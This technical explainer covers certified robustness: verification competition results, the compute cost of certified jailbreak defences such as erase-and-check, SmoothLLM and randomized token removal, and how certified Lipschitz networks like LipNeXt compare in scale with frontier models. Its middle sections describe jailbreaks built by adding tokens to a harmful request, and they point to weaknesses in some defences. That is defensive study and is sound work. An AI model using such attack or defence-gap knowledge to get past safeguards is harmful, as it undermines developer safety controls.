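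Switching to another network does not help much, because the same images tend to be difficult for all of them. Of the 10,000 test images, 2,350 were not certified for any of the six networks at 2/255. If the networks' failures were independent, there would be about 35 such images.

### The 2026 competition

Ten of the 13 tools in the 2026 verification competition, including the top eight, ran on a machine with an A10G GPU. A year earlier, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues listed only four of seven tools as running on a GPU machine.

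Most benchmarks have a total time limit of six hours, so those with more problems allow less time for each. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck settled 92%, and the third-placed tool settled 79%.

These shares depend heavily on which problems are included. Almost a third of the problems come from one benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 weights each, and without that benchmark α,β-CROWN's share is 91%. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on seven benchmarks. Where a benchmark gives only a total time limit, the table lists the average per problem.

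| Benchmark | Weights | Inputs that vary | Limit per problem | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | up to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | up to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| ResNet, Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
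| Networks from certified training | over 10 million | up to 12,288 | 360 s | 38 of 60 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 1,200 s | 18 of 18 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every problem on the largest network, VGG16, but only 62% of those on the tiny vision transformers. The VGG16 problems perturb anywhere from one pixel to all of them, and a problem that perturbs only a few is much easier than a standard robustness certificate. For the ResNets and transformers, the proposers had already removed the images that plain linear bounds could certify, so the share settled would be higher for ordinary test images.

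Verifying the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 neurons each, has become much faster. Problems originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Among the first few dozen problems in the 2026 results, α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for a proof and less than half a second for a counterexample. The organisers subtract its startup time of 5.6 seconds from these times.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, shows where branching is necessary. It searches for counterexamples with PGD and then computes linear bounds, without splitting any neurons. It settled 99% of the malware-classification problems, almost as many as α,β-CROWN, but proved nothing about the CIFAR-100 ResNets or the networks from certified training.

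Some tools also gave wrong answers. α,β-CROWN gave one, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's proposers had filtered out problems with known counterexamples, so it was unlikely to expose a false proof. ACT also made ten errors on other benchmarks, so its vision-transformer result needs confirmation before anyone relies on it.

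### Timeouts on newer networks

Konstantin Kaulen contributed the competition's benchmark of networks trained with certified training. He trained six networks with MTL-IBP, three of them wider than the usual CNN-7. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. The last column of the table is the number of timeouts multiplied by that limit.

| Setting | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Time spent on timeouts |
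|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 658 | 183 h |
| | Wide CNN-7 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 1,433 | 398 h |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 134 | 37 h |
| | Wide CNN-7 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 132 | 37 h |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 236 | 66 h |
| | Wide CNN-7 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 401 | 111 h |

The timeouts alone add up to 832 hours, or almost five weeks on one GPU. On Tiny ImageNet, the standard network's timeouts took 66 hours, more than the 42 hours that Mao and colleagues needed to train theirs, so certification can take longer than training on that data set. Kaulen's network has a clean accuracy five points higher, and the verifier left about three times as many images undecided for it.

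At 2/255, the wider network has higher clean accuracy than the standard one, but its certified accuracy is almost six points lower. Its timeout rate is also nearly eight points higher, so with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, these results don't show which network is more robust. If every image that timed out were robust and the verifier had time to prove it, certified accuracy would be 74.6% for the wider network and 72.6% for the standard one.

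## What does a certified jailbreak defense cost per query?

Certified defences for language models run a model on many altered versions of each prompt, much as randomized smoothing does with images. Some methods run the main model on every version. Protecting against up to 20 tokens added at the end of a prompt takes 21 short checks, but protecting against a few tokens scattered through the prompt can take hundreds of thousands.

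### Counting edits instead of distances

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a language model produce content its developers trained it to refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon. Many jailbreaks add text around a harmful request.

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nothing lies halfway between two tokens, so an attacker can't change each one slightly, as they could the pixels of an image. The attacker also has little reason to keep the change small. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that people who write their own prompts don't need to hide the extra text, which may be longer than the request itself.

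Certificates for text therefore limit how many tokens or characters an attacker may add or replace, but the new ones can be anything. Llama 2, a widely used open model, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10^90 ways to add 20 tokens to the end of a prompt.

The guarantee only needs to show that the defence still recognises a harmful request after the edits, because users rarely want to make a harmless request look harmful.

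### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues' method, erase-and-check, puts a safety filter in front of the main model. It runs the filter on the prompt and on shortened versions of it, and blocks the prompt if the filter labels any of them harmful.

Suppose an attacker adds 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request of 80 tokens. Erase-and-check runs a filter on the full 100 tokens, then on the prompt with the last token removed, the last two removed, and so on up to the last 20. The final version is the original request, so if the filter flags that request on its own, erase-and-check blocks the prompt whatever the 20 added tokens were. The proof requires no sampling and no knowledge of the filter's weights.

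With removals of up to d tokens at the end, the method needs d + 1 checks. If the added tokens form one block anywhere in a prompt of n tokens, it has to try every position and length, which takes

$$1 + n + (n-1) + \dots + (n-d+1)$$

checks. If they may stand anywhere, it has to try every set of up to d tokens:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{d} \binom{n}{j}$$

The table gives the number of checks for two prompt lengths, with the time at 3 milliseconds per check.

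| Added tokens covered | 100-token prompt | 1,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20, at the end | 21 (0.06 s) | 21 (0.06 s) |
| Up to 3, in one block | 298 (0.9 s) | 2,998 (9 s) |
| Up to 3, anywhere | 166,751 (8 min) | 166,667,501 (6 days) |

Two separate blocks of up to three tokens each would take about 42,000 checks for the shorter prompt.

The 3 milliseconds come from Kumar and colleagues' measurements on an A100, with a filter based on DistilBERT, a small language model. Their safe test prompts averaged only 14 tokens. At that length, covering up to four scattered tokens requires about 1,500 checks and took 4.59 seconds. Covering six took 28.11 seconds. For a 100-token prompt, six scattered tokens would require about 1.3 billion checks, or 44 days at the same rate.

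Short prompts also explain why the measured time for single blocks hardly rises with the maximum block length. It was 0.28 seconds for blocks of up to 10 tokens and 0.30 seconds for limits of 20 and 30, because a 14-token prompt has no blocks longer than 14 tokens. For a 100-token prompt, blocks of up to 30 tokens would take 2,566 checks, or about 8 seconds.

Erase-and-check takes the longest on safe prompts. It can stop as soon as the filter flags one version of a prompt, but it has to check every version before it lets the prompt through, so ordinary users wait for the full procedure.

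### What the filter has to do

The certified accuracy of erase-and-check is at least the share of unedited harmful requests that its filter detects. Measuring that share only requires running the filter on the original requests, without attacks or shortened versions. The Llama 2 filter's answers vary at random, so Kumar and colleagues averaged its results over 60,000 runs on requests drawn from a set of 520. It detected 92%. The DistilBERT filter always gives the same answer to the same text, so it needed only one run per request, and it detected all 120 in its test set. With only 120 requests, the true rate could be as low as 97%. Those requests also came from the same collection as the filter's training examples, so it may do worse on other kinds of requests.

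A harmful request that the filter misses has no certificate, and the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the request instead of adding to it.

More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flagged one version in 1,000, and its errors were independent, erase-and-check would block 2% of safe prompts with 21 checks, 26% with 298, and practically all of them with 166,751. Errors on similar versions are not independent, however. Kumar and colleagues also trained the DistilBERT filter on shortened safe prompts to prevent false alarms, and it passed 98.3% of safe prompts when they removed blocks of up to 30 tokens. The Llama 2 filter had no such training, and its accuracy fell faster as the number of checks grew.

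Blocking a prompt when any one of its versions is flagged gives a stronger guarantee than taking a majority vote. Kumar and colleagues show that a vote over the versions with up to 20 tokens removed could certify against additions of at most 10 tokens, because a longer addition could leave the original request and its shortened versions in the minority. Erase-and-check, which needs only one flag, certifies against additions of up to 20 tokens with the same checks.

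Checking only some of the versions is faster but gives up the certificate. In one test, checking a random 30% of the versions detected over 90% of the attacks and took less than 0.03 seconds per prompt. Such a sample includes the exact original request only about 30% of the time, so the filter must often have flagged other versions that still contained some of the added text.

### Small filters and the main model

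A filter like DistilBERT labels a text in one forward pass, while a language model needs about one pass per token it writes, or about 300 for a 300-token answer. DistilBERT also has only about 66 million weights, roughly a hundredth as many as a 7-billion-weight language model. Erase-and-check runs the main model once, and only if the prompt passes the filter.

Using a large model as the filter removes much of this advantage. Kumar and colleagues' DistilBERT version was up to 20 times faster than their Llama 2 version when removing text from the end of a prompt, and up to 40 times faster when removing blocks of text.

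### SmoothLLM

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, run the main model on every copy. Their method works as follows:

1. It makes N copies of the prompt and randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each, such as 10%.
2. The main model answers all N copies.
3. A judge, which can be a list of phrases or another model, decides whether each answer is harmful.
4. If more than half of the answers are harmful, the method returns one of the harmful answers. Otherwise it returns one of the safe ones.

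The method relies on many jailbreaks failing when a few typing errors are added, while the model can still understand an ordinary request with such errors. It needs no training, but it takes about N times the compute of a normal answer. It also has to hold back the text until the judge has evaluated enough of the answers to settle the vote.

Robey and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the attacker's added text is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails exactly when at least k of the added characters have changed. The probability that a single copy is safe then follows from counting. Let the prompt have m characters, s of them added by the attacker, and let the method change c. Ignoring the small chance that a random replacement equals the old character, that probability is

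$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{1}{\binom{m}{c}} \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \binom{s}{i}\binom{m-s}{c-i}$$

The subtracted part is the probability that fewer than k of the c changes fall in the added text. The vote succeeds if at most half of the N answers are harmful. With h for the number of harmful answers, the probability of this is

$$\sum_{h=0}^{\lfloor N/2 \rfloor} \binom{N}{h}\,(1-\alpha)^{h}\,\alpha^{N-h}$$

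This guarantee is weaker than a smoothing certificate for images, which holds for any base classifier. It depends on an unproven assumption about how the model responds to the attack, and it would not cover an attack that still worked after k changes.

### The probabilistic certificate

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption with two known kinds of attack on two 7-billion-weight models. The attacks' success rate fell roughly exponentially as they changed more characters, but did not reach zero. They therefore allow an attack to survive k or more changes with probability at most ε, which multiplies the formula for α by 1 − ε. Setting ε = 0 restores the original assumption.

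In their worked case, an operator wants the defence to succeed at least 95% of the time and accepts ε = 0.05. For one attack on Llama 2, their fitted success rate after k changes is

$$0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013$$

which drops below 0.05 at k = 6. The prompt has 240 characters, the attacker added 100 of them, and the method changes 24. On average 10 of the changes fall in the added text, and at least six do so 97.8% of the time. Multiplying by 0.95 gives α = 92.9%. The probability that the vote succeeds is then:

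| Copies answered | Lower bound on success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% |
| 2 | 99.5% |
| 3 | 98.6% |
| 5 | 99.7% |
| 10 | 99.998% |

Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest ten copies, but by their formula two are enough to reach the 95% target. Two copies do better than three because a tie counts as safe. If the assumption holds, the defence only needs to double the compute per answer.

However, the formula needs ε to hold for each individual attack, and the estimate of ε is an average over many attacks. If one attack in 20 survived every change and the others always failed, the average would still be 5%, but the surviving attack would win the vote no matter how many copies the model answered. A few such attacks would explain why the fitted curve levels off at 1.3%, and at 4.3% for another way of changing characters. In that case, more copies would add computation but little protection.

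The estimate also applies only to the attacks and models measured. A new attack may have a higher ε, and finding out requires new tests.

### Removing tokens at random

In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid assumptions about the attack. Their method keeps the fixed parts of the input, such as the developer's instructions, and hides a random subset of the user's tokens in each copy. The model labels each copy as safe or harmful, and the majority label becomes the final one. Models are poor at judging fragments of text, so they first fine-tune theirs on prompts with random tokens hidden. This noise-augmented alignment serves the same purpose as training image classifiers on noisy images.

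Each certificate used 100,000 copies and a Clopper-Pearson bound on the vote, as in standard smoothing. The full set of certification runs on Llama-3-8B took about 450 H100 GPU-hours.

The method processes the fixed text once, stores the model's intermediate results (the KV cache), and reuses them for every copy. This works only for fixed text that comes before the user's prompt, because the results for later text depend on what the user wrote. If the instructions take 300 tokens and each copy keeps 70 of the prompt's 100 tokens, the cache reduces the work per copy from 370 tokens to 70.

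At about 70 tokens each, 100,000 copies add up to seven million tokens. An 8-billion-weight model needs about 16 billion operations per token, so one certificate would take around two minutes on an H100 running at its theoretical maximum speed. Cheng and colleagues list latencies of 1.95 seconds in one table and 98 milliseconds in another, without saying how many copies these cover. Neither is long enough to process 100,000 copies, even on all eight of their GPUs.

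The proof does not support the certificates that Cheng and colleagues report with 70% of the tokens kept, which cover 92.1% of harmful prompts against one edited token and 73.5% against five. A token changed by an attacker remains in 70% of the copies, and a model that reacted to it could change its label on all of them. That would reverse the majority even if the original vote was unanimous, so the vote alone can't certify a single edit at this setting.

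The error is in the last step of the proof. Let ρ be the probability that a copy contains none of the edited tokens. The argument shows that the winning label's lead has to exceed 2 − 2ρ, but the theorem states 1 − 2ρ. A lead can't exceed 1, so the corrected condition can hold only if ρ is above one half. The table applies this condition to a 100-token prompt with a unanimous vote. The last column gives the accuracy Cheng and colleagues report on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

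| Tokens kept | Reported median edits certified | Most the proof allows | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |

Even the condition printed in the theorem would allow at most seven edits with 70% kept, because 100,000 samples are too few to establish the lead that eight edits would require. But another table gives an average of 14.6 for the same setting. The text also contradicts the tables elsewhere. For example, it gives SmoothLLM's certified accuracy as 4.2%, while the table gives 62.1%.

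A corrected version could still certify a few edits if it hid most of the prompt. The proof compares prompts of equal length, though, so it covers replaced tokens but not text that an attacker adds.

Cheng and colleagues also report that their defence reduced one attack's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2%. That result does not depend on the proof, but it is weak evidence of how the defence would perform against attacks they did not try.

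### Measured time and token cost

The most direct cost comparison comes from a rival method. Li, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *SecurityLingua*, train a small model to pick out the words in a prompt that reveal what the user wants, then pass these words to the main model as a warning. Their method has no certificate. They measured the extra cost of each defence on one A100:

| Defence | Versions per prompt | Extra tokens | Extra time, one by one | Extra time, batched |
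|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | 10 | 4,260 | 2.0 s | 0.50 s |
| Erase-and-check, sampled | 20 | about 9,000 | 4.2 s | 0.88 s |
| SecurityLingua | 1 | 32 | 0.025 s | – |

SmoothLLM's figures are plausible, since each of its ten copies uses 426 tokens, about what a prompt and a short answer would take. Batching cuts the wait to a quarter, but the model still processes the same number of tokens.

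The entry for erase-and-check is a misleading measure of the compute a certificate requires. Li, Ahn and colleagues describe the method as checking 20 random versions of the prompt, but the certified method must check all of them. They also had a model generate an answer for each version, which took about 210 milliseconds per check, compared with 3 milliseconds for Kumar and colleagues' DistilBERT filter on much shorter prompts.

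The certified method can take less compute than the table suggests, or much more. The prompts in this comparison averaged about 290 tokens. Covering 20 tokens at the end would take 21 checks and about 5,900 tokens, all on the small filter. Covering a block of up to 20 tokens anywhere would take 5,611 checks and about 1.6 million tokens. On DistilBERT, that is roughly the computation needed for 15,000 tokens on a 7-billion-weight model, or three to four times SmoothLLM's extra tokens. At 3 milliseconds per check, it would take 17 seconds, but large batches should be much faster because such short texts use only a small part of an A100's capacity.

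SmoothLLM also lowers answer quality, because the user receives a reply to a prompt with random errors in it. In Li, Ahn and colleagues' tests, GPT-4's average score on four benchmarks fell from 69.7 to 58.0 with SmoothLLM, but only to 69.3 with erase-and-check, which passes the original prompt to the main model. Robey and colleagues describe the loss as modest and say that better settings can reduce it. The true loss may be smaller than Li, Ahn and colleagues measured, because they had little incentive to find the best settings for a competing method.

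### Certifying a distribution of prompts

In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue that some failures are inevitable among so many possible prompts, and that methods which track bounds through a network can't handle current language models, so they estimate how often a system behaves well. Lumos is a programming language in which a user describes a distribution of prompts, for example by listing scenarios and the probability of each. The program draws random prompts, a judge marks each response as acceptable or not, and a Clopper-Pearson confidence interval gives a range for the true success rate.

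The examples use 200 to 1,000 samples per distribution, and calls to the model under test take 99% of the running time. An operator runs this sampling once for each model and distribution, so it doesn't have to be repeated for each query. Spread over a million queries, 1,000 samples add one call per thousand queries. SmoothLLM with ten copies would need ten million answers for the same traffic.

In one test, Chaudhary and colleagues showed simulated driving scenes to Qwen2-VL-7B, which reads images and text, and asked whether a right turn was possible. The road was always clear. With 95% confidence, the model answers correctly in 78% to 88% of scenes in clear weather, but in 3% to 10% in heavy rain. Each result took 200 samples. They also found that Qwen-3, a model with 4 billion weights, reveals private email information with a probability of at least 24% under one distribution of adversarial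 prompts.

The sample size limits how low a failure rate Lumos can certify. If all 200 responses are acceptable, the interval still allows a failure rate of up to 1.8%. With 1,000 acceptable responses, that limit falls to 0.37%. The result also depends on the judge, because any response it misjudges is miscounted as a success or failure of the model.

An attacker doesn't draw prompts at random. A model that fails on one prompt in a million would pass any test of this size, and someone who found that prompt could keep using it. Erase-and-check protects against additions an attacker chooses to make to a prompt, but an operator still has to estimate how often its filter recognises harmful requests. A few hundred or a thousand calls to a small filter are enough for that estimate if the test requests resemble those the system will receive.

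## How large are the largest certified networks compared with frontier models?

LipNeXt, the largest network trained for certification, has about 2 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns, mostly its weights). In October 2026, Mistral AI reported that its language model Mistral Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters, roughly 500 times as many. The gap differs for other kinds of certified network, and it is much wider in training compute than in parameters.

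### Three meanings of "largest"

Researchers can train a network for certification, wrap an existing model in smoothing, or use a verifier to prove some property of a network. The table lists large examples of each. The last column shows Mistral Large 4's parameter count divided by the network's.

| Approach | Network | Parameters | Data set | Norm and radius | Certified accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
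| Trained for certification | LipNeXt | 2 billion | ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | 22.4% | 525 |
| | LipNeXt | 2 billion | ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.14 | 41.2% | 525 |
| | SLL X-Large | 1.1 billion | Tiny ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.14 | 23.2% | 950 |
| | CNN-7 (MTL-IBP) | over 10 million | Tiny ImageNet | ℓ∞, 1/255 | 30.7% | up to 105,000 |
| Wrapped in smoothing | Diffusion denoiser and classifier | 857 million | ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | 54.3% | 1,200 |
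| Checked by a verifier | VGG16 | 138 million | ImageNet | ℓ∞, varies | none (18 of 18 problems settled) | 7,600 |

Smoothing uses only the network's outputs, so the only limit on the network's size is the time needed for thousands of forward passes. Wrappers for language models already use larger networks than LipNeXt. Erase-and-check, for example, ran with Llama 2, whose smallest version has 7 billion parameters, but it certifies only that a filter still flags a harmful prompt after an attacker adds tokens.

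The VGG16 result is much weaker than a certified accuracy, because a problem counts as settled even when the verifier finds a counterexample, and some of the problems let the attacker change only one pixel. Also, about 90% of VGG16's weights are in its last three layers, which contain very few of the neurons that make verification slow.

SLL X-Large had more than a billion parameters in 2023, three years before LipNeXt. A LipNeXt with 64 million parameters certified 32.0% of the images on the same test, almost nine percentage points more than SLL X-Large.

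### A certificate from the margin

LipNeXt and SLL X-Large are 1-Lipschitz networks, which means that their Lipschitz constant L, the limit on how fast the output can change with the input, is 1. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on these networks, give the certified ℓ2 radius for an input x with predicted class y as

$$R(x) = \frac{f_y(x) - \max_{i \ne y} f_i(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

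The numerator is the margin between the two highest scores. The √2 accounts for the worst case, in which the top score falls while the runner-up rises by the same amount. If the scores move a total distance d, each of the two then changes by d/√2, so the margin shrinks by √2 d.

If a 1-Lipschitz network scores a photo 2.0 for "frog", 0.5 for "cat" and 0.2 for "ship", the margin is 1.5 and the radius is 1.06.

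A large margin does not certify robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant, L, is known. Brau and colleagues examined one CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, and found that the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of 0.24 at the same image.

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers gives an upper bound on L, the constant for the whole network. A linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. If each of 32 layers can double a vector's length, the bound is about 4 billion, and the certified radii are too small to be useful. The true L may be far smaller, because successive layers rarely stretch the same vectors the most.

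Dividing each matrix by its largest stretch lowers the bound to 1, but the layer then shrinks vectors in every other direction. If each of 32 layers shrank the difference between a frog and a cat by 10%, only about 3% of that difference would reach the output. Orthogonal matrices avoid this because they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length.

Training also has to enlarge the margins. A common method subtracts √2 times the target radius from the correct class's score before computing the loss, so the loss stays high until the margin is large enough to certify that radius.

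Smoothing also produces a Lipschitz function. Brau and colleagues point out that Φ⁻¹(p), the quantity in the smoothing radius, changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance for any base classifier. The noise provides this constant, whereas a 1-Lipschitz network needs a known constant for every layer. That requirement rules out standard attention, the central component of transformers, because attention multiplies input-dependent values by each other, so no finite L holds for all inputs. Researchers have built Lipschitz substitutes for attention, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer using them that has been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

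### The cost of keeping layers orthogonal

An ordinary gradient step changes each weight separately, so an orthogonal matrix does not stay orthogonal. The simplest remedy is to add a loss penalty that grows as WᵀW moves away from the identity. This takes little extra computation, but the matrices are only approximately orthogonal, so the network's Lipschitz constant is no longer known exactly.

Other methods compute the orthogonal matrix from unconstrained parameters. The Cayley transform, for example, starts from any square matrix θ, forms A = θ − θᵀ, and sets

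$$W = (I - A)(I + A)^{-1}$$

W is orthogonal for every θ, but each training step has to invert a matrix for every layer and compute gradients through the inversion. Storing W after training avoids this work at inference. For convolutions, several methods use a Fourier transform to move to the frequency domain and orthogonalise one matrix per frequency. These methods need a forward and an inverse transform for every layer, even at inference.

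LiResNet, an earlier 1-Lipschitz design for ImageNet, instead estimates how much each block can stretch a vector and penalises the product of these estimates. It uses power iteration, which multiplies a vector by the matrix repeatedly until its growth per step settles at the largest stretch. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping too early makes L too small and the certified radii too large, as Brau and colleagues warn.

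LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues published in January 2026, updates the orthogonal matrices directly. It multiplies each matrix X by a small rotation:

$$X \leftarrow X \exp(\Delta), \qquad \Delta^\top = -\Delta$$

The exponential of such a Δ is always orthogonal, and so is the product. Computing a matrix exponential exactly takes too long for large matrices, but large networks train with small steps, so Δ is usually tiny. LipNeXt therefore uses I + Δ + Δ²/2 when the norm of Δ is below 0.05, adds one or two more terms for larger steps, and computes the full exponential only when the norm exceeds 1.

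This adds at most five matrix multiplications per update. For matrices of width C and a batch with N image positions, the extra work is about 10C³ operations per matrix, compared with 6NC² for the forward and backward passes. With C = 5,792 and N = 200,000 (about 1,000 images with 200 positions each), the overhead is roughly 5%, provided the GPUs split the updates instead of each computing all of them.

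The shortened, three-term series can also stretch a vector by up to about one part in a million per update, and this error adds up over thousands of updates. LipNeXt therefore resets each matrix to the nearest orthogonal matrix once per epoch. Without this reset, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.14 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

### How LipNeXt works

Hu and colleagues also removed the convolutions. They proved that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Apart from a possible change of sign, such a filter just shifts the image. LipNeXt therefore uses shifts to move information between positions. Each block does the following:

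1. It adds a learned value for each position, so that later layers can tell positions apart.
2. It multiplies the channels at every position by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. It shifts a quarter of the channels by one position, a sixteenth in each of the four directions.
4. It undoes R and multiplies by another orthogonal matrix M.
5. It adds a bias and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels.

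None of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs, so every block is 1-Lipschitz. The shifts have no weights, but removing them lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%.

Almost all the parameters are in R and M. With 32 blocks of width 5,792, they add up to 32 × 2 × 5,792², or about 2.1 billion.

### Results on ImageNet

Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the two radii. The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, and the time per epoch on eight H100 GPUs. BRONet is a 1-Lipschitz network that uses Fourier transforms.

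| Network | Parameters | Minutes per epoch | Radius 0.14 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 5.3 | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 10.5 | 49.3% / 37.6% | – |
| BRONet, extra generated images | 86 million | – | 52.3% / 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 8.9 | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 17.8 | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

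The smaller LipNeXt has about 20 times as many parameters as LiResNet but takes only 1.7 times as long per epoch, partly because it trains with 16-bit numbers (bfloat16). LiResNet sometimes overflowed in that format and had to use 32-bit numbers, which an H100 processes more slowly. BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers, for which the usual training software has no efficient 16-bit format.

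Scale helps most at the large radius, where the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt certified eight points more than LiResNet. At radius 0.14, it was only half a point ahead of BRONet, which is 23 times smaller and was trained with extra images. Doubling LipNeXt from 1 to 2 billion parameters doubled the time per epoch and added about one point at each radius.

Training LipNeXt for one epoch on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images takes 6.7 milliseconds of GPU time per image. If the forward pass takes a third of that, LipNeXt would need about two milliseconds to classify and certify an image, or about two minutes for the 50,000-image validation set on one H100. The diffusion system takes about eight minutes per image on an A100, but it certifies more than twice as large a share of images at radius 1.0.

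Brau and colleagues question whether LipNeXt's certificates are sound, because its low precision could affect its Lipschitz constant. Rounding to bfloat16 can change a number by up to 0.4%. If rounding made each of the 32 blocks stretch distances by 0.4%, the whole network could stretch them by 14%, and the true radii would be 12% smaller than stated. Computing the stretch of the stored matrices at higher precision would help check this, but would not cover rounding during the forward pass.

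### The gap in training compute

LipNeXt is much further from frontier models in training compute than in parameter count. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so training the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt for one epoch takes no more than 8.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. The table's estimate is based on a generous 1,000 epochs.

| Model | Parameters | Training operations | Compute relative to LipNeXt |
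|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 1,000 epochs | 2 billion | at most 8.5 × 10²¹ | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 390 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4,500 |
| Grok 4 | not published | 5 × 10²⁶ | 59,000 |

Meta published the figure for Llama 3.1 in 2024. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated the figure for Grok 4 in 2025, and newer models may have used more compute. The DeepSeek-V3 figure is calculated from the company's own numbers with the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per training token.

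DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters than Llama 3.1 but took less than a tenth of the compute to train. It is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the weights for each token, in this case 37 billion of 671 billion. Llama 3.1 uses all of its weights for every token.

LipNeXt, an image network, applies each weight matrix at every position of the image, probably a few hundred times per forward pass, while a language model without mixture-of-experts layers applies most of its weights once per token. A 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt may therefore need more computation for one image than a 405-billion-parameter language model needs for one token.

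Neither measure reflects the difference between the tasks. Nobody has trained a 1-Lipschitz network to do what Mistral Large 4 does. LipNeXt only assigns an image one of 1,000 labels, and its best accuracy is 57.0%, compared with 88.6% for the classifier in the diffusion system.

### Can certification follow modern scaling?

Hu and colleagues argue that LipNeXt can scale because it keeps improving as it grows and trains about as fast as much smaller 1-Lipschitz networks. They tested it on a 400-class subset of ImageNet at radius 1.0. With 32 blocks, widening the network from about 64 million to 1 billion parameters raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. That is almost two points per doubling in parameters, and the gains showed no sign of slowing. Making the network deeper helped less. At a fixed width, certified accuracy rose from 26.2% with 32 blocks to 26.9% with 64, then slipped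 to 26.8% with 128.

On the full data set, doubling the network from 1 to 2 billion parameters raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 by 1.3 points. A network the size of Mistral Large 4 would be nine doublings larger. As a rough extrapolation, if each doubling added the same amount, that network would certify about 34% of the images, still 20 points below the diffusion system.

Compute would not be the main obstacle. If training time grew in proportion to network size, an epoch would take about 1,200 H100-hours. The time for orthogonal updates grows faster, which would roughly double that figure. At that rate, 1,000 epochs would take about 2.4 million H100-hours, less than a tenth of the 31 million that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B.

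Data may limit the size of certified networks before compute does. On CIFAR-10, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised its clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered its certified accuracy at radius 0.42 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting on a small data set. By adding images from a diffusion model, they were able to train a network of 512 million parameters that reached 55.8% certified accuracy. They leave training on large collections of captioned images to future work.

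Brau and colleagues doubt that more data will keep helping indefinitely. They cite a measurement by Bernd Prach and Christoph Lampert in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% of certified accuracy. They also cite a scaling study of adversarial training by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, whose best CIFAR-10 network took more than 10²¹ operations to reach 74% accuracy under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching the plateau of about 90% would take around 10³⁰ operations, or 2,000 times the estimate for Grok 4. These accuracies are not certified, so they provide little direct evidence about LipNeXt, but they do show that robustness can require an extreme amount of computation even on a data set of tiny images.

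### Is the certified property worth scaling?

Cullen and colleagues object mainly that a certificate cannot show whether an input has already been attacked, so it may give users a false sense of security. They also argue that certificates cover too little. A certificate for small pixel changes usually does not cover a rotated or shifted image, and the certified radii are often too small to rule out all invisible perturbations. They add that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search.

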